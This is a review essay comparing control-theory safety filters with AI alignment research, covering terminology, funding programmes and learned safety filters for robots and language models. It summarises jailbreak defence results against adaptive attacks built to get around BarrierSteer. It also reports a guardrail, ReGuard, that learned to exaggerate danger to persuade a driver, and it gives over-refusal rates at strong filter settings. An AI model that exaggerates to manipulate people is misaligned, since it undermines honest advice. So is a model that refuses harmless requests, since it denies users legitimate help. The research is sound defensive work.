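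Some alignment researchers are unhappy with both "safety" and "alignment". In *What does it mean for an AGI to be safe*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one of them prefers "alignment" because people often take AI safety to mean building something "useless-but-safe". (Zanella and colleagues made a similar point about a robot that meets the standards by staying switched off.) But the researcher adds that the meaning of "alignment" is shifting too.

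Researchers also disagree about whether alignment is part of safety or safety is part of alignment. Ward puts alignment inside specification, which is one part of safety. Dönmez and Falenska treat safety as one of many possible targets of alignment. They also discuss a survey that makes robustness one of four principles of alignment, whereas DeepMind gave robustness its own heading. Someone who reads that a system is "aligned" therefore can't tell whether its designers tested it for robustness.

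### When translation settles the matter

Sometimes researchers use different words for nearly the same problem. *ConBaT* trains a robot's policy on two sets of examples, one that obeys the safety constraints and one that ends in unsafe states, and calls this safe policy learning. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025) describe a method for language models that learns constraints from positive and negative demonstrations, and formalise the task as a constrained Markov decision process. They call this alignment, so a roboticist who searched only for "safe policy learning" would probably miss their paper.

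Translation can also show that two claims do not conflict. CSET says that modern machine learning methods "do not come with safety guarantees", unlike the methods engineers use for aircraft. Laroche and colleagues, however, describe a machine learning method for safe policy improvement that has theoretical guarantees. CSET is asking for strong evidence that a system will almost never fail dangerously. Laroche and colleagues promise only that

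J_R(new policy) ≥ J_R(old policy),

where J_R is the expected total reward, as before. If the delivery robot's reward ignores collisions, the new policy could satisfy this condition while hitting twice as many people. Both claims can therefore be true. The same check is useful for *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes AI systems with "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees". There the guarantee is a proof that the system meets a safety specification according to a mathematical model of the world, so it depends on the model as well as the specification.

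### Robustness and the wrong goal

Some differences remain after translation, as the meanings of "robustness" show. For a control engineer, a robust filter works under every disturbance within a stated bound. For example, the delivery robot's filter could allow for a wet floor that reduces the robot's braking to 0.8 m/s². Ice that cut the braking to 0.4 m/s² would be outside that bound. The robot would then need 5 m to stop from 2 m/s, and the guarantee would no longer apply.

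Machine learning researchers often study adversarial inputs. Wang and Englander note that tiny changes to an image can make a program misclassify it. If researchers limit the size of the change, their problem looks much like the control engineer's, because both groups look for the worst case within a bound. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) combines the two by studying safe reinforcement learning when something disturbs the agent's observations. A control engineer and a machine learning researcher could translate most of this work into each other's terms.

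Alignment researchers also ask whether a system still pursues the intended goal in a new situation. Suppose the delivery robot was trained in an office where every parcel went to a door with a green sign, and it learned to head for green signs. In a new office where the green sign hangs over a cupboard, the robot may brake correctly on wet floors and recognise people in altered images, but still put every parcel in the cupboard.

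An engineer could try to treat the new office as another disturbance, but would need a bound on how new offices can differ from the old one and a function that measures whether the robot is pursuing the right goal. Control engineers normally have both before they start a proof, while alignment researchers usually have neither, and finding them is a large part of their problem. Better robustness in the engineer's sense could even make the result worse. If the robot now reaches the green sign on 99 trips out of 100 instead of 70, another 29 parcels end up in the cupboard.

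## Venues, funders and careers

Safe reinforcement learning and alignment researchers often publish in different venues and get their money from different funders. This gives them fewer chances to review each other's papers or share a grant, and so to notice when they use the same word differently.

### Where each field publishes

Control engineers and roboticists mostly publish in their own journals and conferences, such as *IEEE Control Systems Magazine* and Robotics: Science and Systems. Alignment researchers use machine learning conferences but also release much of their work as company reports, forum posts and preprints (papers posted online without waiting for peer review). Safe reinforcement learning researchers use both machine learning and robotics conferences.

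*From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) builds safety filters for language-model agents, so it had to cite both fields. For safety filters, it cites the reviews by Wabersich and colleagues in *IEEE Control Systems Magazine* and by Hsu and colleagues in the *Annual Review of Control, Robotics, and Autonomous Systems*. For language models, it cites a conference paper on guardrails and several preprints, including those on Llama Guard and NeMo Guardrails, two tools that screen a model's inputs and outputs. Some of these preprints may since have passed peer review, but an engineer who read only control journals would probably have missed them.

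Some alignment work never appears in a journal. The debate about safe exploration took place on a forum, and OpenAI described the circling boat on its own website. Anyone who searches only databases of peer-reviewed papers will miss both.

Nobody seems to have compared how long publication takes in the two fields. The review by Hsu and colleagues came out in 2023 and is in the journal's 2024 volume, and Pandya and colleagues' 2025 paper reached a conference in 2026, so the two delays were similar. Delay probably matters more to alignment researchers, because a company may replace the model they tested before the paper appears, while a proof about a braking robot doesn't go out of date in this way.

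### What reviewers look for

Work on barrier functions usually includes a proof, and many teams add a trial on a real machine. Guerrier and colleagues, for example, tested their learned policies on a four-wheeled robot. Alignment researchers more often report how a language model behaves. Dai and colleagues had human raters and GPT-4 judge their model.

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that alignment researchers should adopt the stricter standards of safety-critical engineering and require stronger evidence for a safety claim when the possible harm is worse. In commercial aviation, the design target for catastrophic failures is less than one per billion flight hours, though Navaie does not propose that number for AI. Navaie also argues that ordinary AI research rewards novelty and rapid publication, so researchers have little reason to study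 rare disasters.

In a pilot study, Navaie examined ten alignment papers. Nine discussed remaining risks or uncertainty in some detail, and four reported worst-case or adversarial results. None cited an independent replication, audit or outside test of its central claim. With only ten papers, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28 per cent, and only one person coded them. The pilot included no control or robotics papers, so it can't show that engineers check each other's research more often. Aviation regulators inspect aircraft, but a journal paper on barrier functions may have had no independent check either.

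One defence of separate venues is that specialists catch mistakes that other people miss. A control engineer reviewing a barrier function would ask whether the robot's brakes are strong enough to satisfy the condition everywhere in the region, which a machine learning reviewer might not think to ask. But a control engineer might not notice that the test prompts for a language model came partly from the same searches as its training prompts, as they did in *Safe RLHF*. A mixed conference that assigned reviewers from only one field to each paper could therefore accept weaker work than either field would alone.

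The defence is persuasive for proofs and experimental details, but weaker for assumptions that a whole field shares. Reviewers who all expect the cost function to be given are unlikely to ask whether it measures the right thing.

### Who pays for the research

Defence money has funded much of the work on proving that learned controllers are safe. DARPA, the US military's research agency, launched a programme called Assured Autonomy to make machines that learn, such as driverless vehicles and drones, more predictable. Existing assurance methods assumed that a machine stops learning once it is in use. The programme therefore aimed at "continual assurance", in which engineers establish safety provisionally at the design stage, then monitor and update their assessment as the machine and its surroundings change (DARPA, 2017). In its overview of the programme, *Assured Autonomy*, DARPA gives priority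 to test problems with military vehicles but promises publicly available tools.

Boeing also took part, working with the University of California, Berkeley, in the 18-month first phase of the DARPA program, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Industry-University Research Teams Explore Autonomous Tech Safety Methods Under DARPA Program*. The research institute SRI reports its share of the funding as $2.02 million in *ALES in Assured Autonomy*. After the first phase, DARPA (2020) still described formal safety assurance as lagging behind the rest of the technology.

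Alignment researchers depend more on AI companies, which employ many of them directly, and on philanthropists. One of the best-known philanthropic funders is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It works closely with Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports that it has directed more than $4 billion since 2014 across all its causes, including global health. It recently granted two Canadian professors $412,500 over two years to make AI agents safer, according to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025).

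These figures do not give total spending for either field, because AI companies seldom publish what they spend on alignment, and a grant for a safer robot may also pay for general robotics.

### The Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (SLES) was the largest documented attempt to combine the two sources of money. The US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, ran it in partnership with Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *$20 Million in NSF Grants for Safety Research*, described the call for proposals as the result of a year of negotiation.

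In *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), NSF planned to spend $10 million on about nine awards in each of the 2023 and 2024 financial years. Open Philanthropy recommended a $5 million grant to the programme, equal to a quarter of the planned $20 million, and classified it under potential risks from advanced AI. Under the programme's terms, NSF alone chose the winners. Staff of the two philanthropies could observe the review and read unsigned reviews, but could not take part in any proposal.

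NSF's call used language from both fields. It listed "competently achieving unintended objectives" as a failure, which is close to what alignment researchers call pursuing the wrong goal. NSF also invited methods for interpreting the internal logic of learned models. It required applicants to define safety precisely for the whole system, list the conditions under which it would hold, and show how they would test it. Applicants for the larger grants had to experiment on an actual learning system, or NSF would return the proposal without review.

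An engineer could meet these requirements for the delivery robot by defining safety as half a metre of clearance and stating a range of floor friction. The requirements are harder to meet for a chatbot because its conditions of use include anything a person might type. NSF also excluded research on defending systems against adversaries, which seems to rule out much of the work on jailbreaks. These rules are a documented incentive that favoured people trained in control or verification.

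The first awards fit that pattern. NSF announced 11 projects worth a total of $10.9 million. Judging by NSF's summaries, eight were about autonomous machines, power systems or safe reinforcement learning. Researchers at Princeton, for instance, planned a system to monitor self-driving cars and home robots and intervene when necessary. Two projects dealt mainly with generative AI, including one at Harvard on checks and fail-safes for systems like ChatGPT. The last was about recognising data unlike a model's training data.

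Money from a funder worried about advanced AI therefore went mostly to engineers working on machines, and it did not obviously bring them together with alignment researchers. *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches* (Malikopoulos and Vamvoudakis, 2025) describes an award shared by Cornell and Georgia Tech. The project combines model-based and model-free learning, but its subject is monitoring and safe learning in complex environments, which is already familiar to control researchers.

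Some projects still had counterparts in alignment. Nikolai Matni told the University of Pennsylvania's GRASP Lab that he and his colleagues wanted to identify "safety rich data", meaning data that are especially useful for learning about risk. A four-legged robot that mostly walks on flat ground collects plenty of data, but little of it would help the robot avoid a fall. Dai and colleagues had a similar problem when they searched for prompts that still produced harmful answers. The two teams could plausibly have compared methods, though there is no record that they did.

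The last deadline was in January 2024, and NSF has since archived the call. The research continues, because the smaller grants could last three years and the larger ones four. One award listed by CPS-VO, an online community for research on cyber-physical systems (machines controlled by software), runs until September 2027.

### A workshop in Philadelphia

NSF required SLES grant holders to meet every year. They combined the February 2025 meeting with a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, whose stated purpose was to broaden the programme's scope. The workshop's report, *Science of Safe AI* (2025), explains that most SLES investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems or formal methods. The organisers therefore also invited many researchers in machine learning theory and language processing.

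The programme in the ASSET Center's *NSF Workshop on the Science of Safe AI* was varied. The 21 short talks by grant holders included one on verifying how learning systems behave over time, one on watermarking and one on a robot that learns from demonstrations to help older people at home. The posters included "Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots". One of the four working groups discussed attacks on language models and agents, a subject that the original call had largely left out.

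The guest list was less varied. It had more than 70 names, nearly all from universities or NSF, with a few from places such as IBM Research. It listed nobody from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind or an independent alignment organisation. The workshop brought together control engineers and academic machine learning researchers, but few of the people who do much of the best-known alignment work.

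Participants wrote that researchers from different communities were "just beginning" to address AI safety from their own perspectives. They also argued that government should pay academics to study safety, because companies give it a lower priority when it is hard to make money from. The argument may be correct, but the participants had a financial interest in making it because they would receive the funding.

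There is little evidence of lasting collaboration, and no public evaluation of SLES seems to exist. The closest thing to a result is the paper by Pandya and colleagues. Two of its authors, Andrea Bajcsy and Jaime Fisac, attended the workshop, and the team later presented the paper at the second conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), in 2026. The paper shows that roboticists can take control theory to an audience concerned with AI in general. It is weak evidence of the programme's influence, however, because the authors thank NSF without mentioning SLES, and Bajcsy and Fisac had already proposed combining the two kinds of safety in *Human-AI Safety* in 2024.

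### AI companies join a government forum

A newer programme, AI Forge, includes the companies that were missing in Philadelphia. DARPA and NSF developed it with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that works on AI standards and testing. DARPA drew the programme's research challenges partly from a January 2026 workshop with eight leading AI companies (DARPA, 2026). It says it involves both universities and companies because some research needs very large computing resources as well as deep work on a particular mission, and neither group can easily do both alone.

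The programme's three subjects are interpretability, adversarial robustness and "AI control", which is not the same as control theory. AI Forge connects universities with AI companies, and the projects it funds will determine whether it also connects control theory with alignment. In August 2026, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* listed 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

Its grants also differ from those of SLES. DARPA has offered $750,000 to $3 million or more for projects of up to a year.

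| Funding | Amount per project | Longest duration | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLES, smaller projects | Up to $800,000 | 3 years | Up to $267,000 |
| SLES, larger projects | Up to $1.5 million | 4 years | Up to $375,000 |
| Coefficient Giving's grant to the two Canadian professors | $412,500 | 2 years | $206,000 |
| AI Forge | $750,000 to $3 million or more | 1 year | $750,000 to $3 million or more |

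The averages assume that each project runs for its full term. A one-year grant suits a team that already has the staff and skills it needs. A project that pairs a control theorist with an alignment researcher may do better with less money over three years, because the two would first have to learn each other's methods. Britain's Safeguarded AI programme, which supports research on mathematical guarantees for AI, is another government attempt to connect the fields.

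### Training, equipment and jobs

A student usually learns one field's methods from a supervisor who works in it. Control students learn to prove properties of dynamical systems, while many alignment researchers learn to train and test large models. This training carries over into later work. Most of the investigators funded by SLES came from control and neighbouring subjects, even though the call was broadly worded and the programme had philanthropic money.

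The fields also differ in equipment. Guerrier and colleagues needed a robot, an arena and tracking cameras, which few groups that study only language models would own. Roboticists seldom have access to the internal workings of a company's best models. Pandya and colleagues did not need that access, because they trained their filter on a small open model with about a billion parameters. The filter could check other models' actions without access to their weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour). They used GPT-4o and GPT-5 only by sending them prompts. A university group can therefore do this kind of work, but it could not have studied the internal workings of those two models.

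Pandya and colleagues also needed simulators that show the consequences of each action, such as a crash or an overspent budget. They note that many tasks for software agents still lack reliable simulators. Building them would help both fields, but it might do little for a young researcher's career if reviewers prefer new algorithms. The effect on careers is a guess, since nobody appears to have measured how hiring committees in the two fields treat such work.

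Pay may well draw researchers from universities to AI companies, as is commonly argued, but it does not by itself explain why the fields are separate, because makers of robots and self-driving cars also hire from universities. Testing pay as an explanation would require comparing job offers to people with similar skills.

Some people have moved between the fields with little apparent difficulty, including Pieter Abbeel and most of the *Safe RLHF* team. But the published record probably makes moving look easier than it is, because it would not show, for example, a control engineer who applied for alignment jobs and got none.

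## Safe sets inside generative models

The safety filters described so far use measurements, such as a robot's speed and its distance from a wall, and equations for how those measurements change. For some failures, engineers have neither. If the delivery robot carries an open cup of coffee, anyone can tell from a photograph whether it has spilled, but few people could write equations for how the liquid moves when the robot turns. Since 2025, several teams have handled such failures by running reachability analysis inside a generative model, using the model's internal numbers instead of measured positions and speeds. Some of the same researchers have since filtered the actions of language models.

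### Latent safety filters

Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built a filter for robots that work from camera images. They call it a latent safety filter because it uses a latent state, the compressed description of the images that a neural network produces. The method has four steps:

1. Train a world model. An encoder turns each camera image into a latent state z, and a second network predicts the latent state that follows each action.
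2. Label recorded images as safe or failed, and train a classifier ℓ(z) that is positive for safe states and negative for failed ones.
3. Learn a value function V by reinforcement learning on the world model's predictions, so that the real robot doesn't have to cause any more failures.
4. Before each action, predict the next latent state. If V is above a small threshold there, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise it follows a safety policy learned together with V.

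The value function V satisfies the same Bellman equation as in the braking robot example, except that ℓ(z) is the margin and an average over the world model's possible predictions replaces the single next state. In one simulation, the latent state had 544 numbers, far too many to compute V on a grid, so the team trained a neural network to approximate it.

Nakamura and colleagues measured how much accuracy the latent filter loses by relying on images. They used a simulated car that had to avoid one round obstacle, a problem small enough to solve exactly, and started the car in 250 states from which it could still avoid a collision. A filter given the car's true position prevented a collision in 246 cases, and the latent filter did so in 240.

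In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch and tilt the red blocks but not topple them. A policy trained with a penalty for toppling still toppled blocks in 18 of 50 runs, and adding the latent filter reduced this to 10. The team also tried a filter from constrained reinforcement learning that estimates the risk of breaking a constraint. With a loose threshold, the robot toppled blocks in 14 runs. With a strict threshold, it toppled blocks in 11 runs but failed to finish the task in 35. Fifty runs are too few to measure these differences precisely, but the unfinished runs show that the risk-based filter was sensitive to its threshold.

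A real robot then had to lift an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The team trained the world model on 1,300 recordings, including 150 demonstrations that ended in spills, and labelled the failures by hand. They tested the filter on a deliberately bad policy, which they had trained on a sealed bag to lift from the closed end. Without the filter, the policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing most of the bag. With the filter, it spilled in four, and in three of those only one sweet fell out. The filter also let a good policy lift the bag normally, so it did not prevent spills just by keeping the robot still.

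The filter still worked with Skittles bags of other colours and with a black cloth on the table. It did not prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bag, which were stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suspect that the encoder represented these bags as similar to Skittles bags, but the world model, trained only on Skittles, mispredicted how they would move.

### When the world model is wrong

A world model can wrongly predict safe outcomes for dangerous actions. Seo and colleagues give an example in which a simulated car must stay out of a rectangular region, and the world model's training data never showed the car entering it. When they used the model to predict a path into the region, the next predicted image showed the car jumping to a safe place outside. A filter trained on such predictions would treat driving into the region as harmless.

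Their remedy, UNISafe, trains several networks to predict the next latent state and measures how much they disagree, after subtracting the randomness that each network expects anyway. It then counts strong disagreement as a failure:

ℓ_new = min{ ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) },

where u is the disagreement, ε is a threshold and κ is a scaling factor. If u is above ε, the margin is negative even if the image looks safe. The reachability calculation therefore steers the robot away from unfamiliar situations as well as known failures.

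Seo and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three, with 1,000 starting positions. The arm failed in 41 per cent of runs with no filter, 30 per cent with the original latent filter and 20 per cent with UNISafe. The share of runs that ran out of time rose from 1 to 8 per cent.

UNISafe sets the threshold with conformal prediction, a statistical method that calibrates a limit on data held back from training. The resulting guarantee is that false alarms should be rare in situations like those in the training data, but it does not limit how often UNISafe misses a real danger.

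Networks trained on the same data can also agree on a wrong answer. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) added a slippery patch to a simulated road, which made the car go one and a half times as fast as in training. The networks' disagreement barely changed, and the car crashed. Another filter, ACoFi, which adjusts its threshold when its safety values are inconsistent from one step to the next, also failed, because values learned from a wrong world model can be perfectly consistent.

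Cao and Bansal instead compare each prediction with what the cameras show a moment later. Their filter uses the size of recent errors to set the radius of a region around the next predicted state, then searches that region for the lowest safety value. Suppose the predicted state has a value of 0.4 and the filter intervenes if the lowest value in the region falls to 0.15. If recent predictions were accurate, the region is small and its lowest value might be 0.35, so the robot continues. After bad predictions, the region might be large enough to include a state with a value of 0.05, and the filter would intervene.

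On a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, this filter prevented many runs from failing. When the world model received delayed images, the best of the other filters prevented only half as many failures. In a simulated task with similar disruptions, UNISafe had the fewest failures but often left the robot stalled.

The method can respond only after it observes an error, so the car must already be on the slippery patch. Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius, but the limit is loose. With their simulation settings, the limit is that in at least 95 per cent of 100-step episodes, the error exceeds the radius on no more than 47 per cent of steps. The proof also assumes that the robot's new runs resemble the ones used for calibration, but the filter's interventions can make them differ.

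### Stating the constraint in words

Each of these filters has a fixed failure set, and changing it normally means training a new filter. In an earlier example, a robot told to avoid caution tape marked the area on a floor map and updated its reachability calculation. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) instead trains one filter that takes the constraint as a written input, such as "avoid the milk box". A related system, AnySafe (2025), takes the constraint as a picture of the failure.

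Tabbara and colleagues tested their filter on a simulated arm that had to move a block without touching objects named as forbidden. Without a filter, the arm always finished but hit a forbidden object in 76 per cent of 50 scenes. With a filter that used camera images, it hit a forbidden object in 46 per cent of scenes and finished in only 40 per cent. In a wiping task, the filter reduced collisions from 84 to 72 per cent, but the arm wiped away an average of 6 per cent of the dirt, down from 62 per cent.

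The instruction's wording did affect the filter. In tests where the controller steered the arm towards one of two objects, the arm touched the object the instruction didn't mention in 74 per cent of runs and the forbidden object in 26 per cent. With objects absent from the filter's training data, the figures were 60 and 52 per cent, so the filter barely distinguished between them.

The filter also learned what counts as a failure from exact positions in the simulator. Tabbara and colleagues tried 11 vision-language models, which answer questions about images, in place of these positions. The most accurate, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised only 56.4 per cent of the failures. Another model recognised 85.6 per cent but raised false alarms on nearly two thirds of the safe images. Users of the filter can therefore state a constraint in words only after an engineer has defined it in numbers.

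### From refusal to recovery

Pandya and colleagues apply the same method to agents that run on language models. Guardrails such as Llama Guard block inputs or outputs that seem unsafe, but blocking an output is not always safe. If an agent is steering a car towards an obstacle, refusing to act will cause a crash. The team therefore wanted a guardrail that could also choose a safe action.

In their formalism, the world has a true state, such as a car's position or the contents of a shopping cart, and the agent receives only a text description of it. The agent's action is a string of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The dynamics describe how the world changes as a result, including any part played by a person who follows the agent's advice. The latent state z summarises the recent text and actions. The failure margin depends on what happens in the world and not on the wording of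 the agent's output. In the shopping test, it is

ℓ = budget − cart total.

The guardrail learns a value Q(z, a), the lowest margin expected after action a if the agent then acts to keep the margin as high as possible. If Q is above zero, the guardrail allows the action. Otherwise it chooses the action with the highest Q.

For example, suppose a cart contains items costing $20, $15, $15, $15, $10 and $5, and the budget is $50. The agent can remove two items, and only the total at checkout counts. Removing the $20 item first leaves $60, and removing a $15 item then brings the total to $45, so Q is 5. If the agent removes the $5 item first, the best it can do next is remove the $20 item, which leaves $55, so Q is −5. The guardrail would therefore block removing the $5 item first, even though doing so would reduce the bill.

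The guardrail, ReGuard, is a version of the billion-parameter open model Llama-3.2-1B that Pandya and colleagues retrained so that its score for each possible next token is a Q value. They considered only the tokens with the highest probability under the original model, to keep ReGuard from producing nonsense. Training took 66 to 150 hours on a single graphics card, depending on the task.

**Driving.** In the first test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two fixed obstacles, and a language model chose at each step whether to turn left, turn right or go straight. The table shows what happened when each system made all the decisions. It also gives the release dates of the language models that the team used without further training.

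| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter that saw the car's true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Policy trained on that filter's choices | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal thinking (August 2025) | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 31.7% | 68.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 23.4% | 70.2% |
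| Llama-3.1-70B (July 2024) | 22.8% | 76.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B (September 2024) | 22.3% | 72.5% |

ReGuard did much better than models many times its size, but it had been trained on this road, with the obstacles in the same places. The general models had only a prompt, and GPT-5 ran on a setting that allows very little reasoning. The result shows that a small model can learn a safe set from text, but not how a newer model with time to reason would drive.

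ReGuard also overestimated its ability to recover. It rejected only 56 per cent of the actions from which its own fallback then failed to save the car (a true-negative rate of 0.56). It wrongly rejected only 1 per cent of the actions from which the best fallback could have recovered.

In a shopping task, an agent had to bring a cart's total below $50 by removing up to five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any special training. The original one-billion-parameter model succeeded with five, so the improvement is a difference of only two of eight carts.

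In the last test, ReGuard wrote advice to a driver, played by another language model. ReGuard's prompt included the correct action, so this tested whether it could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out what was safe. When ReGuard gave advice only in moments it judged dangerous, the driver's success rate rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. With a driver who acted only on advice that seemed urgent, it rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. For this driver, ReGuard had learned to stress the danger and write the action in capital letters.

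ReGuard's training objective measured whether the car stayed safe and reached its goal, but not whether the advice was accurate. An alignment researcher might worry that a guardrail trained this way could learn to exaggerate if that made people steer more safely.

### Filters on words and hidden states

*CBF-LLM* (Miyaoka and Inoue, 2024) applies control theory to the text itself, by placing a barrier function filter between a language model and its output. A separate classifier scores the text so far, with positive scores for acceptable text, and the filter removes any next token that would lower the score too quickly. If the score is 0.6 and the filter allows a drop of at most 30 per cent per token, the next token must leave the score at 0.42 or higher. Because the text that results from adding a token is known exactly, the score can never become negative as long as an allowed token remains.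 But this guarantee applies only to the classifier's score, and the classifier may be wrong about the text.

In *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, Karnik and Bansal (2025) treat the writing of an answer as a path through the language model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally as it processes each token. They train a value function to estimate how unsafe the rest of the path will become, which can give a warning before any harmful words appear. Somil Bansal also worked on *When World Models Lie*, and Andrea Bajcsy co-wrote the original latent filter paper and *From Refusal to Recovery*. As with *Safe RLHF*, the method reached language models partly because people who worked on it also worked on language models.

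In *Barrier Steering*, Tran, Verma and colleagues (2026) introduced BarrierSteer, which changes the hidden states directly. They first collect safe and unsafe answers and record the hidden state at every token. They then train a barrier function b to be positive for states from safe answers and negative for those from unsafe answers. Each label applies to a whole answer, so a harmless opening word counts as unsafe if the answer later becomes harmful.

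When b is negative during use, the program makes a small correction before the model continues. It solves the same kind of problem as a robot's barrier function filter:

minimise ‖u − (z_t − z_{t−1})‖² subject to ∇b(z_t)·u ≥ −αb(z_t).

Here z_t is the current hidden state, z_t − z_{t−1} is the change the model just made, and u is the corrected change. The gradient ∇b is the direction in which b rises fastest. A formula gives u directly, so each correction takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with at least 140 milliseconds for an earlier method that searches for its corrections.

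Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with automated methods for getting models to comply. They trained the barriers on 320 kinds of harmful behaviour and tested them on 80 others. They also used an adaptive attack designed to get around the defence. The table shows percentages before and after adding BarrierSteer to four models, all released between July 2023 and October 2024.

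| Model | Known attacks that succeed | Adaptive attacks that succeed | Harmless prompts refused | Maths problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5 → 0.0 | 70 → 53 | 28 → 32 | 74.2 → 73.7 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2 → 0.8 | 74 → 20 | 20 → 21 | 64.2 → 62.6 |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1 → 1.3 | 72 → 2 | 42 → 43 | 20.9 → 20.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9 → 0.7 | 62 → 25 | 28 → 29 | 24.9 → 13.0 |

The results for known attacks are strong, but the barriers were trained on the same nine attack methods. The adaptive attack is a better test because it was not part of the training, and it succeeded more than half the time on Gemma. BarrierSteer preserves the models' usefulness, as the paper claims, except that Qwen's mathematics score nearly halved. An automated classifier evaluated the answers, and the paper cites the same classifier as a source of training labels, so the test may partly measure how well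 the barriers reproduce the classifier's labels.

Increasing α makes the corrections stronger. With α at 0.3 instead of 0.01, adaptive attacks on Qwen succeeded 1.3 per cent of the time, but the model refused 70 per cent of harmless prompts and its score on a general-knowledge test fell from 56 to 44 per cent.

### What the guarantees still cover

A guarantee depends on both the dynamics and the failure set, so a control engineer would want to know what replaces them in each method.

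| Method | Dynamics | Failure set | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent safety filter (Nakamura and colleagues) | A learned world model | Images labelled as failures | None |
| UNISafe (Seo and colleagues) | A learned world model with an uncertainty estimate | Labelled failures and unfamiliar situations | Few false alarms in familiar situations |
| Error-based filter (Cao and Bansal) | A learned world model with an allowance for recent errors | Images labelled as failures | A limit on how often errors exceed the allowance |
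| ReGuard (Pandya and colleagues) | A simulated road, shop or driver | Crashes and overspending | None |
| CBF-LLM | Adding a token to the text | Text that a classifier scores below zero | The score stays positive if an acceptable token exists |
| Karnik and Bansal's filter | Changes in hidden states as the model writes | Hidden states linked to unsafe text | No proof for the learned values |
| BarrierSteer (Tran and colleagues) | A correction added to the last hidden state | States where a learned barrier is negative | A local condition on the barrier |

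None of these guarantees rules out the harm itself, whereas a proof about a braking robot does if its assumptions hold. BarrierSteer comes closest in form, because Tran and colleagues prove that each correction satisfies the barrier condition. But they assume that the program can move the hidden state in any direction by any amount. The next hidden state comes from the language model, which need not follow their equation. They acknowledge that the guarantee depends on the barrier having learned the right property and applies to hidden states, not to the text.

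The condition is also weak at their usual setting. If b is −1 and α is 0.01, the correction only has to raise b by 0.01. Even if the equation described the model perfectly, b could still be about −0.37 after 100 more tokens. The proof therefore does not explain the attacks' low success rates, which are an experimental result.

Pandya and colleagues suggest that engineers could add a statistical guarantee after training. Like the statistical guarantees for robot filters, it would apply only to situations similar to those tested.

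### Are these only classifiers?

The experiments compare complete filters with ordinary classifiers, and they provide some evidence that the filters are more than classifiers described in terms of barriers and reachable sets. If the proofs do so little, the filters may seem to be only that, since a network labels states as safe or unsafe and a program acts on the label.

A filter based on reachability can react earlier than a failure classifier. In the block-lifting simulation, Nakamura and colleagues replayed a run that ended with both red blocks on the table. Their failure classifier reacted at step 28, when the blocks had fallen. The value function became negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip and the robot could no longer save them. Both used the same latent states, so the earlier warning came from the reachability calculation.

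Pandya and colleagues tested whether a good recovery policy could make up for a late warning. They trained a classifier modelled on Llama Guard to recognise actions that would cause a crash at the next step, and paired it with the policy that had reached the goal in 81.9 per cent of runs on its own. Used only as a fallback, this policy hardly improved the success rate, because the classifier triggered it when the car was already too close to avoid a crash. ReGuard, whose monitor and fallback were trained together, had the highest success rate with each of the three language models that controlled the car. Stopping the simulation at each warning produced the fewest failures, but a real car at speed can't stop instantly.

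The evidence for BarrierSteer is more about how it corrects unsafe states than how it detects them. Tran and colleagues kept the learned barrier as a trigger but replaced the calculated correction with one that was the same for every text. This version blocked far fewer attacks, so the original method does more than detect unsafe states. But BarrierSteer only learns which hidden states tend to occur in harmful answers and does not calculate whether a better continuation exists. This makes it much closer to ordinary classification than ReGuard's value function is.

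Reachability may also be less useful for a chatbot than for a robot. A language model that only writes text can nearly always stop or refuse before it completes a harmful answer, so it seldom reaches a point where failure is unavoidable. An agent that has signed a contract or sent a payment often cannot undo the action, so an early warning and a planned recovery are much more useful for such agents.

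## Robots driven by foundation models

Since about 2023, language models have controlled real robots as well as simulated cars and shopping carts. That year, Google researchers presented PaLM-E, a language model that also takes in camera images and sensor readings and can write a plan for a robot. Within months came RT-2, which also generates the robot's movements. Researchers call models like RT-2 vision-language-action models, or VLAs.

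Robots driven by foundation models concern both roboticists and alignment researchers. For example, someone might tell an office delivery robot to take peanut biscuits to a colleague with a nut allergy. The robot can drive slowly, keep half a metre from everyone and hand over the plate with almost no force, and the colleague may still end up in hospital. No limit on speed or force would block this command, because the harm comes from what the robot delivers and to whom. Training the model to refuse harmful requests may not block it either, since the same request would be harmless for nearly anyone else.

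In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) call this kind of safety "semantic". It means respecting common-sense constraints too numerous to list in full, such as not putting a soft toy on a hot stove and not pointing a knife at someone.

### From the instruction to the motors

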